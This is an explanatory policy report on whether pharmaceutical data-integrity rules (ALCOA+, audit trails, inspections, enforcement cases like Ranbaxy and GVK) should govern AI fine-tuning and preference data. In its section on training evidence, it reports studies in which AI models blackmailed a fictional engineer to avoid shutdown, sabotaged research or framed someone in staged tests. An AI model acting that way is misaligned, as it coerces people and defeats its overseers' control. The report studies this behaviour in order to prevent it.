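# Data integrity standards for the preference and fine-tuning data that shape AI models' values

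## How training data gives a model its values

Data integrity is the completeness, consistency and accuracy of data from creation to disposal. Drug regulators have detailed standards for it, which require firms that develop or make medicines to keep records that are attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Regulators act against firms whose records fall short. AI developers also depend on large sets of records. After training a model on general text from the web, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic adjusts it with fine-tuning data (examples of how to respond) and preference labels (records that someone judged one response better than another). These data strongly influence whether the finished model refuses a dangerous request, flatters the person using it or takes a side on immigration.

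Much of the preference and fine-tuning data has come from raters, whom the developer or an outside data vendor pays to compare, score, write or correct responses. A tired rater can click at random, a vendor can bill for comparisons that nobody made, and an engineer can quietly drop results that make a chart look worse. Drug inspectors look for similar conduct in laboratories and clinics. Judging whether their record-keeping rules would also work for AI training data requires first understanding how the data affect a model.

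### The stages of training

A language model is first trained to predict the next word. This stage, called pretraining, gives it fluency and a great deal of knowledge, but no settled way of treating users.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts, each paired with a response they want the model to imitate, and train the model to assign that response a higher probability. The procedure includes no check on whether a response deserves imitation, so training makes false answers more probable in the same way as true ones.

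The next stage uses comparisons, because good demonstrations take time to write and people can often pick the better of two answers that they could not have written themselves. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed what developers have published about this work and found the same basic design across model families, in which a rater ranks two or more of the model's responses to one prompt. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, raters ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields up to 36 pairs, so one careless ranking can add dozens of bad comparisons to the data.

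The comparisons train a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of responses A and B. Only the gap between them affects P, so adding ten to both changes nothing. If raters prefer A in 70 out of 100 comparisons, setting P to 0.7 gives a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split gives a gap of zero, and a 90/10 split gives a gap of about 2.2. Training searches for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

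The same arithmetic shows how bad labels shrink the gap. If a fifth of those 100 comparisons came from raters clicking at random, the expected split would be 66/34 and the gap would fall to 0.66. If those raters instead reversed their true choices, the split would be 62/38 and the gap 0.49. The formula cannot distinguish carelessness or fraud from honest disagreement, because each looks like a weaker preference.

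In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores. Unchecked, this can lead the model to produce odd text that happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty from the reward. Training then maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage. β sets how strict the penalty is. A flaw in the labels reaches the language model through the scores and can affect its responses to prompts that no rater saw.

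Some developers, including those of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, use direct preference optimisation, which does not require a separate reward model. It applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

Developers now also use models for much of the raters' work. A model can compare responses against a list of written principles, write the demonstrations, or produce essays and stories about how an AI system should behave. Such material is called synthetic data, and Chalkidis notes that Meta acknowledged it made up most of the training data for Llama 3.

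### Evidence that the data changes conduct

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) examined when in this sequence a model picks up its opinions. The researchers trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them at intervals during training with 550 questions on eleven contested topics, such as abortion and immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of taking each stance, which is a narrow definition but a measurable one.

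Fine-tuning changed the models' values quickly, and the direction depended on the dataset. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, raised its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38 within the first 9% of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks meant to teach instruction-following, raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of an answer supporting immigration by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suspect that the model picked up its neutrality from GPT-3.5, which wrote the chatbot's replies in WildChat and tended to avoid taking sides.

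Preference training on a standard public dataset had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call its effects minimal, which seems slightly overstated. Most of the shifts they report are under 0.15, but support for action on climate change rose by 0.27 with one training method. They attribute the weak effect to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses in such datasets usually express similar views and comparing them provides little information about values. When they built synthetic pairs that differed in values, preference training could reshape the model's stances. Comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer are presumably closer to those synthetic pairs.

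A 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind also suggests that fine-tuning shapes a model's values. Its interpretability team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained, gave them only the usual fine-tuning, and compared them with the released versions. The two sets behaved very similarly on tests of safety, cheating and over-refusal. The team does not claim that the finding applies to other companies' models, or that it will necessarily hold for future Gemini models.

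The most detailed evidence on conduct, rather than opinions, comes from Anthropic. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated what in the training of Anthropic's own model, Claude, had allowed this and which data would stop it. They attribute the behavior mostly to Claude 4's safety data, almost all of which was ordinary chat, with no examples of the model acting through tools such as email. They think that in this unfamiliar setting the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pretraining, much of it from science fiction.

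In the main experiments, researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it then misbehaved in three staged dilemmas, which tested for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| About 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens, or word fragments) of an AI declining similar temptations | 15% |
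| Similar transcripts in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| The reasoned transcripts, scaled up to 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing their own ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The gap between 15% and 3% matters for record-keeping. Every transcript in both datasets shows the AI doing the right thing, so a reviewer who checked only the final action would pass them both. The difference was an extra instruction that Kutasov and colleagues gave the model while it was writing the better transcripts, then deleted before training. The training file therefore lacked the line that best explained its effect. The advice data was similarly sensitive to how it was produced. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why, the misbehaviour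 rate was 19%.

A separate experiment used documents instead of conversations. Training on a mix of texts about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In further runs, the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

Training on close copies of the test reduced misbehavior on the test but did not improve results on separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never blackmailed anyone, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. All of these results are a company's measurements of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot fully explain why some of the methods work. But the comparisons are controlled, and they are good evidence that the data makes a difference.

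It is less certain how far the difference extends. Seven months later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cautioned that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's team, also at Anthropic, studies the internal workings of models and now spends much of its effort tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems.

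One reason for poor generalization is that examples leave much unspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on different sets of synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same transcripts expressing those preferences. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. Nobody could have predicted this from the transcripts alone. What a dataset teaches depends partly on what the model trained on before it, so a useful record would have to cover the earlier documents too.

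### What developers disclose

Outsiders know less about this data than they did a few years ago. Chalkidis searched the public documents of six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, including who the raters were, what instructions they had and how the developer filtered their work. The most complete answers date from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI reported using about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, described how it screened them and published their guidelines. In its early work, Anthropic used American crowdworkers, mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and did not filter them by how well they agreed with each other. It also released about 160,000 of their comparisons, the only such release among the six families. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many raters it used or their backgrounds.

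A preference label depends on the instructions given to the rater. OpenAI told its raters to prioritize helpfulness when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Raters could correctly make opposite choices between the same two responses under these instructions, and a record of only their choice would not show which instruction applied.

Later documents include little of this. In its 2025 report on Claude 4, Anthropic said in general terms that workers hired through outside platforms pick the model outputs they prefer, for use in training, but it did not say how many comparisons they made. OpenAI's report on GPT-5, from the same year, does not mention whether or how the company used human judgments in training. Chalkidis accepts that commercial secrecy may play a part but gives more weight to other causes: developers' attention has moved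 to reasoning and tool use, the methods may have changed too little to be worth describing, and models now write much of the data. *Teaching Claude Why* is a partial exception because it describes step by step how Anthropic made one dataset. The survey covers only what companies chose to publish. A company that publishes nothing may still keep excellent internal records, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does.

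### The argument for drug-style rules

The case for holding this data to something like the drug regulators' standard rests on five premises:

1. Preference and fine-tuning data shape the values on which a model acts.
2. Corruption in the data can escape tests of the finished model.
3. Good records would expose the corruption.
4. Developers and vendors can keep such records at the scale on which they work.
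5. Someone can inspect the records and punish failure.

"Corruption" here covers fabricated labels, careless ones, selective deletion and examples that someone planted on purpose.

The evidence so far supports the first premise well. The experiments show that changing the data changes the model, sometimes by a lot, but also that a person may read a dataset and still not be able to predict what it will teach. The premise is better supported as a claim about the whole sequence of training data, including synthetic documents, than as a claim about any single file of preference labels.

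Developers need to check data records as well as the finished model only if testing can miss faults that bad data causes. The claim that records would expose corruption needs separate support, because a complete, tidy record can still describe a worthless judgment. That claim holds only if fabrication or neglect leaves a trace that a reviewer could find, such as a missing original or an impossible timestamp.

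Scale matters because developers collect millions of comparisons, many from vendors' staff they never meet, and because a model can generate examples faster than anyone can read them. The premise could hold for some kinds of data and not others, in which case rules might cover only part of the data.

A developer that accepted the first four premises might keep careful records to help its own engineers find out why a model has started to misbehave, without showing the records to anyone else. A binding standard also requires inspection by an outsider who has the right to see the records, the skill to understand them and the power to impose a penalty.

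## What data integrity means in drug regulation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains what it expects of drug makers' records in *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), a set of 18 questions and answers. CGMP stands for current good manufacturing practice, the minimum rules for how firms make, test and store medicines. FDA inspectors had been finding more and more violations involving data. The agency uses the definition of data integrity already given, and abbreviates the five qualities a record should have, from attributable to accurate, as ALCOA.

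The guidance is not legally binding. The legal duties come from the regulations it cites in title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR). Where FDA writes "should" without citing a regulation or statute, it is making a recommendation, and some well-known parts of the drug model are recommendations.

### The five terms

Stan Woollen, an FDA official, coined the acronym ALCOA in the early 1990s as a memory aid for public speaking. In *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, Woollen (2010) finds nearly all of its requirements in one paragraph of FDA's older rules for laboratory studies, 21 CFR 58.130(e). That paragraph requires staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", date and sign each entry, and leave the original entry visible when they change it.

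For manufacturing, FDA links each term to several rules, mostly in part 211, which covers finished medicines. The fullest definitions are in *Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* (2021), from the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of medicines inspectorates from many countries.

| Term | Meaning | Main rules in 21 CFR |
|---|---|---|
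| Attributable | A reader can identify the person or computer system that did the task, and when | 211.101(d), 211.122, 211.186, 211.188(b)(11) |
| Legible | A reader can make out the record and understand it without ambiguity | 211.180(e) |
| Contemporaneous | Staff recorded the action or decision as it took place | 211.100(b), 211.160(a) |
| Original | The firm has the first capture of the information, or a true copy | 211.180, 211.194(a) |
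| Accurate | The record truthfully represents the facts | 211.22(a), 211.68, 211.188 |

Accuracy is the hardest of these to judge from the record alone. PIC/S expects firms to ensure it indirectly, through calibrated equipment, trained staff and reviews of whether people followed procedure. Woollen notes that the word can also mean conforming to a standard, which in a laboratory study is the written protocol. A rater's preference label may not correspond to any measurable fact, so this second meaning could be more useful for AI training data.

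All five terms depend on metadata, the context a reader needs to understand a value. FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as "mg". Metadata can also include the time of the measurement, the user's ID and the instrument's ID. Under sections 211.188 and 211.194, firms must keep the metadata needed to reconstruct the activity. Likewise, a preference label such as "Response A preferred" means little without the prompt, the rival response and the rater's instructions.

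### Complete, consistent, enduring and available

Four more terms came from clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on expectations for electronic source data* (2010), written by a group of trial inspectors, lists "complete", "consistent", "enduring" and "available" alongside the original five. Spectroscopy's *Is Traceability the Glue for ALCOA, ALCOA+, or ALCOA++?* (2022) credits the agency with all four additions. Some of the credit seems to belong to CDISC, a body that sets data standards for clinical research. The inspectors built their paper around twelve requirements that CDISC had published in 2006, one of which already included "complete" and "consistent".

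A complete record includes everything critical to recreating an event. A consistent record has the same units, date formats and rounding throughout. An enduring record lasts as long as anyone might need it, and an available record is accessible to reviewers and inspectors in readable form during that time. PIC/S and the World Health Organization's *Guideline on data integrity* (2021) use all nine terms, known as ALCOA+.

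Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, uses the acronym ALCOA rather than ALCOA+. Its *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018) says that the "plus" only adds emphasis and that the MHRA's expectations are the same under either acronym. The FDA also uses ALCOA, but its regulations separately require complete data from all tests and backups that are safe from alteration or loss. AI developers have no such regulations to supplement the acronym, so they would do better to write out all nine terms.

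A 2021 European draft added a tenth term, "traceable", which produced the name ALCOA++. It means that an inspector can follow the record from the first measurement to the reported result and back. Many people in the field think the other nine terms already imply this. The *Spectroscopy* column replies that people may fail to act on a duty that is only implied, which is a fair point about any list newcomers will have to use.

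### One test, from injection to batch release

Suppose a firm needs to check the dose in a batch of 100 mg tablets. An analyst dissolves some tablets, and a liquid chromatography machine injects a little of the solution into a stream of liquid and pumps it through a packed column. Different substances leave the column at different times, and a detector plots each as a peak. Software then compares the area of the drug's peak with that from a standard solution of known strength:

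dose found = known dose × (sample peak area / standard peak area)

If a 100 mg standard gives an area of 50,000 units and the sample gives 47,000, the tablets contain 94 mg. The batch fails if the limits are 95 to 105 mg.

WHO's *Good chromatography practices* (2020) asks laboratories to log each sample on arrival and, before the first injection, to define a sample set, which fixes the vials and their injection order. The analyst signs in under a personal account, because a shared login would not show who did the work, and chooses a stored method that only authorised staff may change. The analyst then runs a system suitability test, injecting a standard repeatedly to check that the instrument is precise enough that day. WHO discourages "trial injections" outside the sample set, which an analyst could use to learn a tablet's result before deciding whether to run the official test.

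FDA expects the software to save the data after every injection instead of at the end of the set. Otherwise an analyst who saw a bad peak forming could abort the run and leave no record of it. The audit trail should also include aborted and incomplete injections, and the firm should investigate and justify them.

To calculate an area, the software draws a baseline under the peak, so moving that line changes the result. A slightly lower baseline might raise the sample's area from 47,000 to 47,700 and the calculated dose from 94 to 95.4 mg, which passes. Analysts sometimes have honest reasons to redraw a baseline, such as two overlapping peaks, so the rules allow it. But they must follow a written procedure and keep every result, including the original 94 mg. WHO also wants a recorded authorisation and justification for any integration done by hand.

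The audit trail makes such a change visible. FDA defines it as a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped electronic record that lets a reader reconstruct how someone created, modified or deleted data. Here it would show the analyst's name, the time of the run, both baselines, both results and the stated reason for the change. A printout of the final chart would show only a tablet at 95.4 mg. FDA presents audit trails as a way to meet several manufacturing rules, including section 211.68 on computer systems and section 211.194 on laboratory records.

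A second person must then review the original laboratory records, under section 211.194(a)(8). FDA expects whoever reviews a record to review its audit trail too, and compares this to looking at the crossings-out on a paper form. The file then goes to the quality unit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 211 Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* gives this unit the authority to approve or reject drug products. The unit must review the batch's production and control records before the firm releases the batch. It also receives any result the laboratory declared invalid, together with the investigation that justified setting the result aside. If a firm hires an outside laboratory, WHO still holds the firm ultimately responsible for the integrity of the data.

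MHRA lets reviewers rely on exception reports instead of reading every line of every log, and it does not expect routine forensic checking. Exception reports are searches for types of abnormal event that the firm has defined in advance. Any organisation with millions of records would need a similar shortcut, but reviewers who rely on it can miss a kind of manipulation that nobody thought to search for.

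These safeguards fail if the analyst also controls the software. A system administrator can typically delete files, edit the database and change settings. With those rights, the analyst could erase the 94 mg result, set the clock back, test another tablet and leave a record that looks clean to both reviewers. FDA therefore recommends that administrators be independent of the people responsible for a record's content. MHRA more specifically advises that nobody who generates, reviews or approves the data should have administrator rights. It also expects a lasting record whenever an administrator amends the audit trail or switches it off.

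These controls have limits. The administrator may be independent of the laboratory but still works for the firm, so the arrangement offers little protection against senior managers who want false results. The software can log only what happens inside it. If the analyst fills the vial from a different batch, every later entry in the audit trail can be correct without revealing the substitution.

### Integrity, quality and security

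People often use "data integrity" and "data quality" interchangeably, partly because regulators have changed how they use the terms. Woollen and an older FDA guidance on computerized systems in clinical trials both presented ALCOA as the elements of data quality. MHRA now separates the two terms. It defines quality as the assurance that data are exactly what the firm intended to produce and fit for their purpose, treats ALCOA as one part of quality, and warns that controls for integrity do not necessarily guarantee quality. Data security is narrower and here concerns whether outsiders can get in and alter the data.

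Each can fail while the other two hold:

- **Quality.** A firm stores tablets at 25°C for two years and tests them on schedule, with faultless and well-protected records. It then uses the results to set a shelf life for a country where warehouses often reach 35°C. The records are true, but they do not answer the question.
- **Integrity.** An analyst writes correct weights on scrap paper, copies them correctly into the official notebook that afternoon and throws the paper away. The numbers are right and no outsider has touched them. FDA still forbids the practice, because nobody can now check the notebook against the first record.
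- **Security.** A laboratory leaves its server open to the internet with the factory password. Nobody has found it yet, so the data remain complete and useful, but an intruder could change them tomorrow.

Most of the drug rules described here deal with data integrity. If these rules were applied to preference data, an auditor could confirm that a particular rater chose response A at 10:14 under version 3 of the instructions, but not that those instructions were sound or that A was the better response.

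Preference data would also count as risky under the regulators' criteria. Both MHRA and PIC/S warn that the risk to data rises when a process is complex or inconsistent and its outcomes are open-ended and subjective. That description fits AI raters' work well, though neither regulator had it in mind. An inspector who doubts a test result can often have a retained tablet tested again and expect roughly the same number if the first result was sound. Repeating a preference rating is a weaker check, because a second rater's disagreement is by itself only weak evidence that anyone did anything wrong.

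### Why a sound pill can be adulterated

These rules get their legal force from section 501(a)(2)(B) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, under which a drug is adulterated if the methods, facilities or controls used to make it do not conform to good manufacturing practice. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* tells consumers that there is not necessarily anything wrong with such a drug, and that the agency usually advises patients to keep taking it. Even without direct evidence of a defect, FDA can ask a court to seize the drugs or to order the firm to stop its violations. It can also bring criminal cases seeking fines and jail time.

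FDA's main justification for data integrity rules is that testing alone cannot ensure the quality of a whole batch. Testing destroys tablets, so a manufacturer might test only 100 from a batch of two million. If 1% of the batch (20,000 tablets) were faulty, a random sample of 100 would miss all the faulty tablets about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If 0.1% were faulty, the sample would miss them all about 90% of the time. Reliable records of how the firm made the whole batch help show whether the untested tablets are sound.

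A firm has to rely largely on its own test results to prove that its pills are sound. If it has been deleting those results, neither the firm nor the regulator knows which batches were good. The law therefore punishes the firm for its paperwork even when patients have come to no harm and, as FDA concedes, the risk from the drug could be minimal. This may seem harsh, but the firm is the party that could have prevented the problem.

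Drug law thus already accepts that tests of the finished product can miss faults. The reason is somewhat different for AI. Testing does not use up a model as it does a tablet, so a developer can run millions of prompts. But the situations a model meets vary more than the tablets in a batch, which are supposed to be alike, so even a very large test may leave out the ones that matter. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour in unfamiliar situations is an example.

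The drug rules are also limited in scope. 21 CFR Part 11 sets requirements for electronic records and signatures, such as being able to give inspectors complete, human-readable copies. It applies mainly to records that other FDA regulations already require a firm to keep. Regulators and consultants have begun to apply the same thinking to AI used inside drug companies. PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a draft revision of the manufacturing rules on documentation released for comment in July 2025, would make a firm accountable for the integrity of any record it produces or processes with AI. IntuitionLabs' *Data Integrity in AI* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI training to drug firms, applies each term of ALCOA+ to machine learning and recommends that every label carry a timestamp and the annotator's ID. It calls such controls engineering advice where no regulation requires the underlying record.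 The preference labels used to train a general chatbot fall into that category because no drug regulation requires anyone to keep them.

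## What enforcement against false drug data found and achieved

European and American regulators have suspended or downgraded hundreds of medicines because they could no longer trust the data behind them. The argument for drug-style rules depends on good records exposing corruption and on someone being able to inspect those records and punish failure, and these cases test both premises.

### Ranbaxy

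Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian maker of generic drugs, pleaded guilty to fabricating data and producing substandard drugs, and paid $500 million. The case began in 2007, when Dinesh Thakur, a former executive, blew the whistle, according to Chemistry World's *Company has pleaded guilty to fabricating data and producing substandard drugs*. Thakur had been Ranbaxy's global head of research information and portfolio management (Trade Arabia, *Ranbaxy pleads guilty, to pay $500m settlement*), so he probably saw more of its data than an inspector who visits one plant.

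The FDA's first measures were partial. In 2008 it barred about 30 drugs from two of Ranbaxy's Indian plants, citing manufacturing deficiencies. In 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data in drug applications and stopped reviewing applications from a plant in northern India. This freeze was to last until Ranbaxy proved its truthfulness, according to the journalist Eban (2013) in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling ‘adulterated drugs’*.

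In January 2012, the US government filed a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, against the drug maker Ranbaxy. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*, Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist. Backdating a test breaks the rule that records be contemporaneous, and a result for a nonexistent sample is not based on any original measurement.

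The decree barred certain plants from making drugs for the US market until they met US standards. It also required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to audit applications containing data from the affected plants. The company had to withdraw any application that contained false data, set up a separate office of data reliability, and pay for further outside audits.

Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013, six years after Thakur came forward. Courthouse News lists the charges: three counts under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and four of knowingly making false statements to FDA. The company paid $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims. The Justice Department called this the largest drug safety settlement with a generic manufacturer up to then, according to the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG, *Generic Drug Manufacturer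 Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013). Thakur's award of $48.6 million came out of the federal share.

The penalties did not fix data practices across the whole company. After the plea, FDA banned a fourth Ranbaxy plant in India. Inspectors there had found evidence that workers retested batches until they got the results they needed, then overwrote the failed results in the plant's database, according to Fierce Pharma's *India's top drug regulator says he will do surprise inspections*. Before the plea, FDA had still trusted Ranbaxy to some extent. In November 2011, with the data problems unresolved, it let the company use its exclusive first rights to sell generic Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. A year later, Ranbaxy recalled 41 lots of the drug because they contained glass particles.

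### Laboratories that test for many companies

Ranbaxy falsified data about its own products. Many generic drug firms instead buy their key evidence from a contract research organisation, much as AI developers buy labels from data vendors. That evidence is usually a bioequivalence study, in which volunteers take the generic and the original drug, and a laboratory measures how much of the active substance reaches their blood. One organisation may run such studies for dozens of clients.

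French inspectors visited one of these organisations, GVK Biosciences in Hyderabad, in May 2014 (Mezher, 2015, *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues*). They examined nine studies and found manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) in every one (FDAnews, *EU Bans Generics Due to Flawed Studies*). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the practice had apparently gone on for at least five years.

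EMA's *GVK Biosciences* explains that the manipulation of electrocardiograms cast doubt on the site's trials in general because it was systematic, had lasted for years and involved many staff. It did not by itself prove any bioequivalence result wrong, since an electrocardiogram does not measure how much of a drug is in the blood. This reasoning is harsh on any honest study done there, but EMA had no reliable way to identify those studies.

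EMA then checked whether each product had adequate data from other sources. Its January 2015 statement, reprinted in Bionity's *GVK Biosciences*, covers more than 1,000 medicines, counting each form and strength separately. More than 300 had adequate data and stayed on sale. EMA recommended suspending the other 700 or so, except where a country had no good alternative. Some companies asked for a re-examination, which spared one product from suspension. The European Commission made the decision binding in July 2015, 14 months after the inspection. EMA had found no evidence that any of the medicines was harmful or ineffective.

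In the next case, FDA inspectors found that Semler Research in Bangalore had substituted and manipulated volunteers' samples, and WHO raised serious concerns after its own inspections, according to CenterWatch's *EMA suspends Semler’s medicines over flawed studies*. EMA decided that no Semler study could support an approval. Audit trails can miss fraud such as sample swapping.

The case of Synapse Labs in Pune shows how few products may have a second source of evidence. Inspectors found irregularities in its study data and inadequate documentation and computer systems, and in July 2023 Spain's medicines agency asked for a Europe-wide review. According to EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd*, Synapse had tested over 400 medicines for companies in the EU, and only about 35 had enough other data to remain authorised or continue towards approval, roughly 9% compared with about 30% of the GVK products.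 A re-examination added one more medicine to this group.

The Commission's binding decision on Synapse came in May 2024, ten months after the review began. As with GVK, EMA's *Synapse* reports no evidence of harm or lack of effectiveness. If patients had no good alternative to a medicine, national authorities could postpone its suspension for up to two years, presumably because going without it seemed riskier than taking a drug whose supporting study regulators had rejected. The maker still had to supply new bioequivalence data within one year.

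### Copied results in FDA applications

According to *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026), FDA has issued notifications about six contract research organisations since 2011: Cetero Research in Houston (2011), Semler (2016), Panexcell Clinical Lab in Mumbai and Synchron Research Services in Ahmedabad (both 2021), Synapse (2024) and Raptim Research in Mumbai (2025). Ren is a deputy director in the FDA office that reviews bioequivalence studies, but spoke in a personal capacity. The presentation also describes three cases in which FDA found problems in the data, but doesn't name the laboratories.

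In the simplest case, a study's reports gave different drug concentrations for the same subject and treatment. Ren illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. With the corrected values, the study failed to show bioequivalence, and reviewers suspected deliberate bias.

The second case began with a study that dosed two groups of fasting volunteers one week apart at the same clinic. Reviewers compared the generic (the test product) with the original (the reference) on peak concentration in the blood and total exposure over time. The ratio of test to reference should be close to 1, and FDA normally requires its confidence interval to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

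| Measure | Subjects | Test, mean | Reference, mean | Test/reference ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak concentration (ng/mL) | 1–30 | 1,342 | 416 | 2.86 |
| Peak concentration (ng/mL) | 31–86 | 465 | 1,094 | 0.32 |
| Total exposure (ng·h/mL) | 1–30 | 3,036 | 1,227 | 2.77 |
| Total exposure (ng·h/mL) | 31–86 | 1,238 | 2,730 | 0.36 |

(The ratios are geometric means, so dividing one column by the other does not reproduce them exactly.)

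In one group the generic seemed to deliver almost three times as much drug as the original, and in the other about a third as much. Two groups of healthy people should not differ this much. The ratios in the two groups are close to reciprocals, since 1/2.86 is 0.35 and 1/2.77 is 0.36. Swapping the test and reference products in one group would produce this pattern, and reviewers suspected that someone had done so during dosing, sample collection or analysis. The applicant offered to repeat the study at another organisation but did not explain the difference.

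Reviewers also found pairs of subjects, one from each group, whose drug concentrations followed nearly identical curves. People absorb and clear a drug at different rates, so such matches suggest that two sets of results came from the same blood. At the laboratory, which Ren calls site A, FDA inspectors found a notebook listing pairs of subjects with matching curves. Ren does not explain who kept it or why, but someone at the laboratory evidently knew about the matches.

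FDA then widened the search to every generic application that relied on a study from site A. Reviewers ran software to look for anomalies, checked repeat analyses and discrepancies between reports, and used studies of the same drugs from other laboratories as controls. The controls did not have the same oddities. Some products had also failed in a larger study at another organisation and passed in a smaller one at site A. The opposite would be expected, because a larger study measures the ratio more precisely, which makes it easier for a truly equivalent drug to pass.

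FDA concluded that it could not rely on anything from the site and sent the laboratory a letter rejecting its studies. It announced that companies would have to repeat the studies at different organisations, whether their drugs were awaiting approval or already on sale. It changed the rating of the approved generics to "BX", which means FDA lacks the data to call them equivalent to the original. Pharmacists usually cannot substitute a BX product for the original without asking the prescriber.

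In Ren's last case, a laboratory called site B tested two products on donated skin, measuring how fast the drug passed through five skin sections per donor for each product. Reviewers found near-identical curves for supposedly different donors, including donor 15 in one company's study and donor 8 in another company's. FDA again ordered the studies repeated elsewhere and gave the approved generics a BX rating.

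### Who found the falsehoods and who paid

Neither company in the skin case could have spotted the match alone, because each had only its own study, while FDA had both. If a data vendor sold the same invented comparisons to two AI developers, neither developer could spot the duplication unless someone could examine both purchases.

Good records therefore expose corruption only if somebody compares them with one another or with the physical evidence. Site A's figures might have looked acceptable one subject at a time, but they looked suspicious when compared with figures from other subjects, reports and laboratories. Detailed records make such comparisons possible. They also make data harder to fabricate, because a forger has to produce plausible variation across thousands of values.

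Inspectors found the problems at GVK, Semler and Synapse, so insiders and statisticians are not the only people who catch fraud. But the French inspectors reached GVK only after at least five years of manipulation. Evidence from clinical trials also suggests that inspectors do better when they already suspect a problem. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) covered 2,248 FDA inspections from 2010 to 2015. Inspections tied to a marketing application made up 80% of the total but led to 23% of the 104 letters about serious violations. For-cause inspections, which FDA makes when it suspects a problem, led to the other 77%. Surprise may explain some of that gap. According to *A 7-Year Analysis of the U.S. FDA Good Clinical Practice Inspection Outcomes*, FDA normally announces routine clinical-trial inspections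 in advance but not for-cause ones.

In the contract laboratory cases, much of the burden fell on companies that, as far as the regulators reported, had not falsified anything themselves. EMA suspended the authorisations of the laboratories' clients, and FDA required applicants to repeat the studies. Site A itself got an "untitled letter", which FDA uses in its clinical-trial programme for violations below the threshold for a warning letter. The public notice surely did the laboratory more harm, since every drug company could see from it that the laboratory's studies were worthless as evidence.

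This arrangement is practical because a regulator can always reach the company that wants to sell the drug, while the laboratory may be abroad and may close. It also gives clients a reason to check their suppliers before FDA does. But a client may audit conscientiously and still miss a fraud that shows up only when several clients' data are compared. The best protection for those companies was a second study done elsewhere, which kept the 300 GVK products on the market.

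### Whether inspection deters falsification

Nobody can directly count the frauds that inspection prevented. The available studies measure related things, such as whether people break the rules again after a sanction.

Jung and colleagues followed 90 clinical investigators (the doctors who run a trial at a particular site) after FDA had sent them letters citing serious violations. By the follow-up, 63 of them, or 70%, no longer ran trials under FDA's drug centre. FDA inspected the other 27 again and found no violations by 16 of them. The other 11 had committed violations, but none serious enough for another such letter. Nine of those 11 had repeated a type of violation that FDA had cited them for before.

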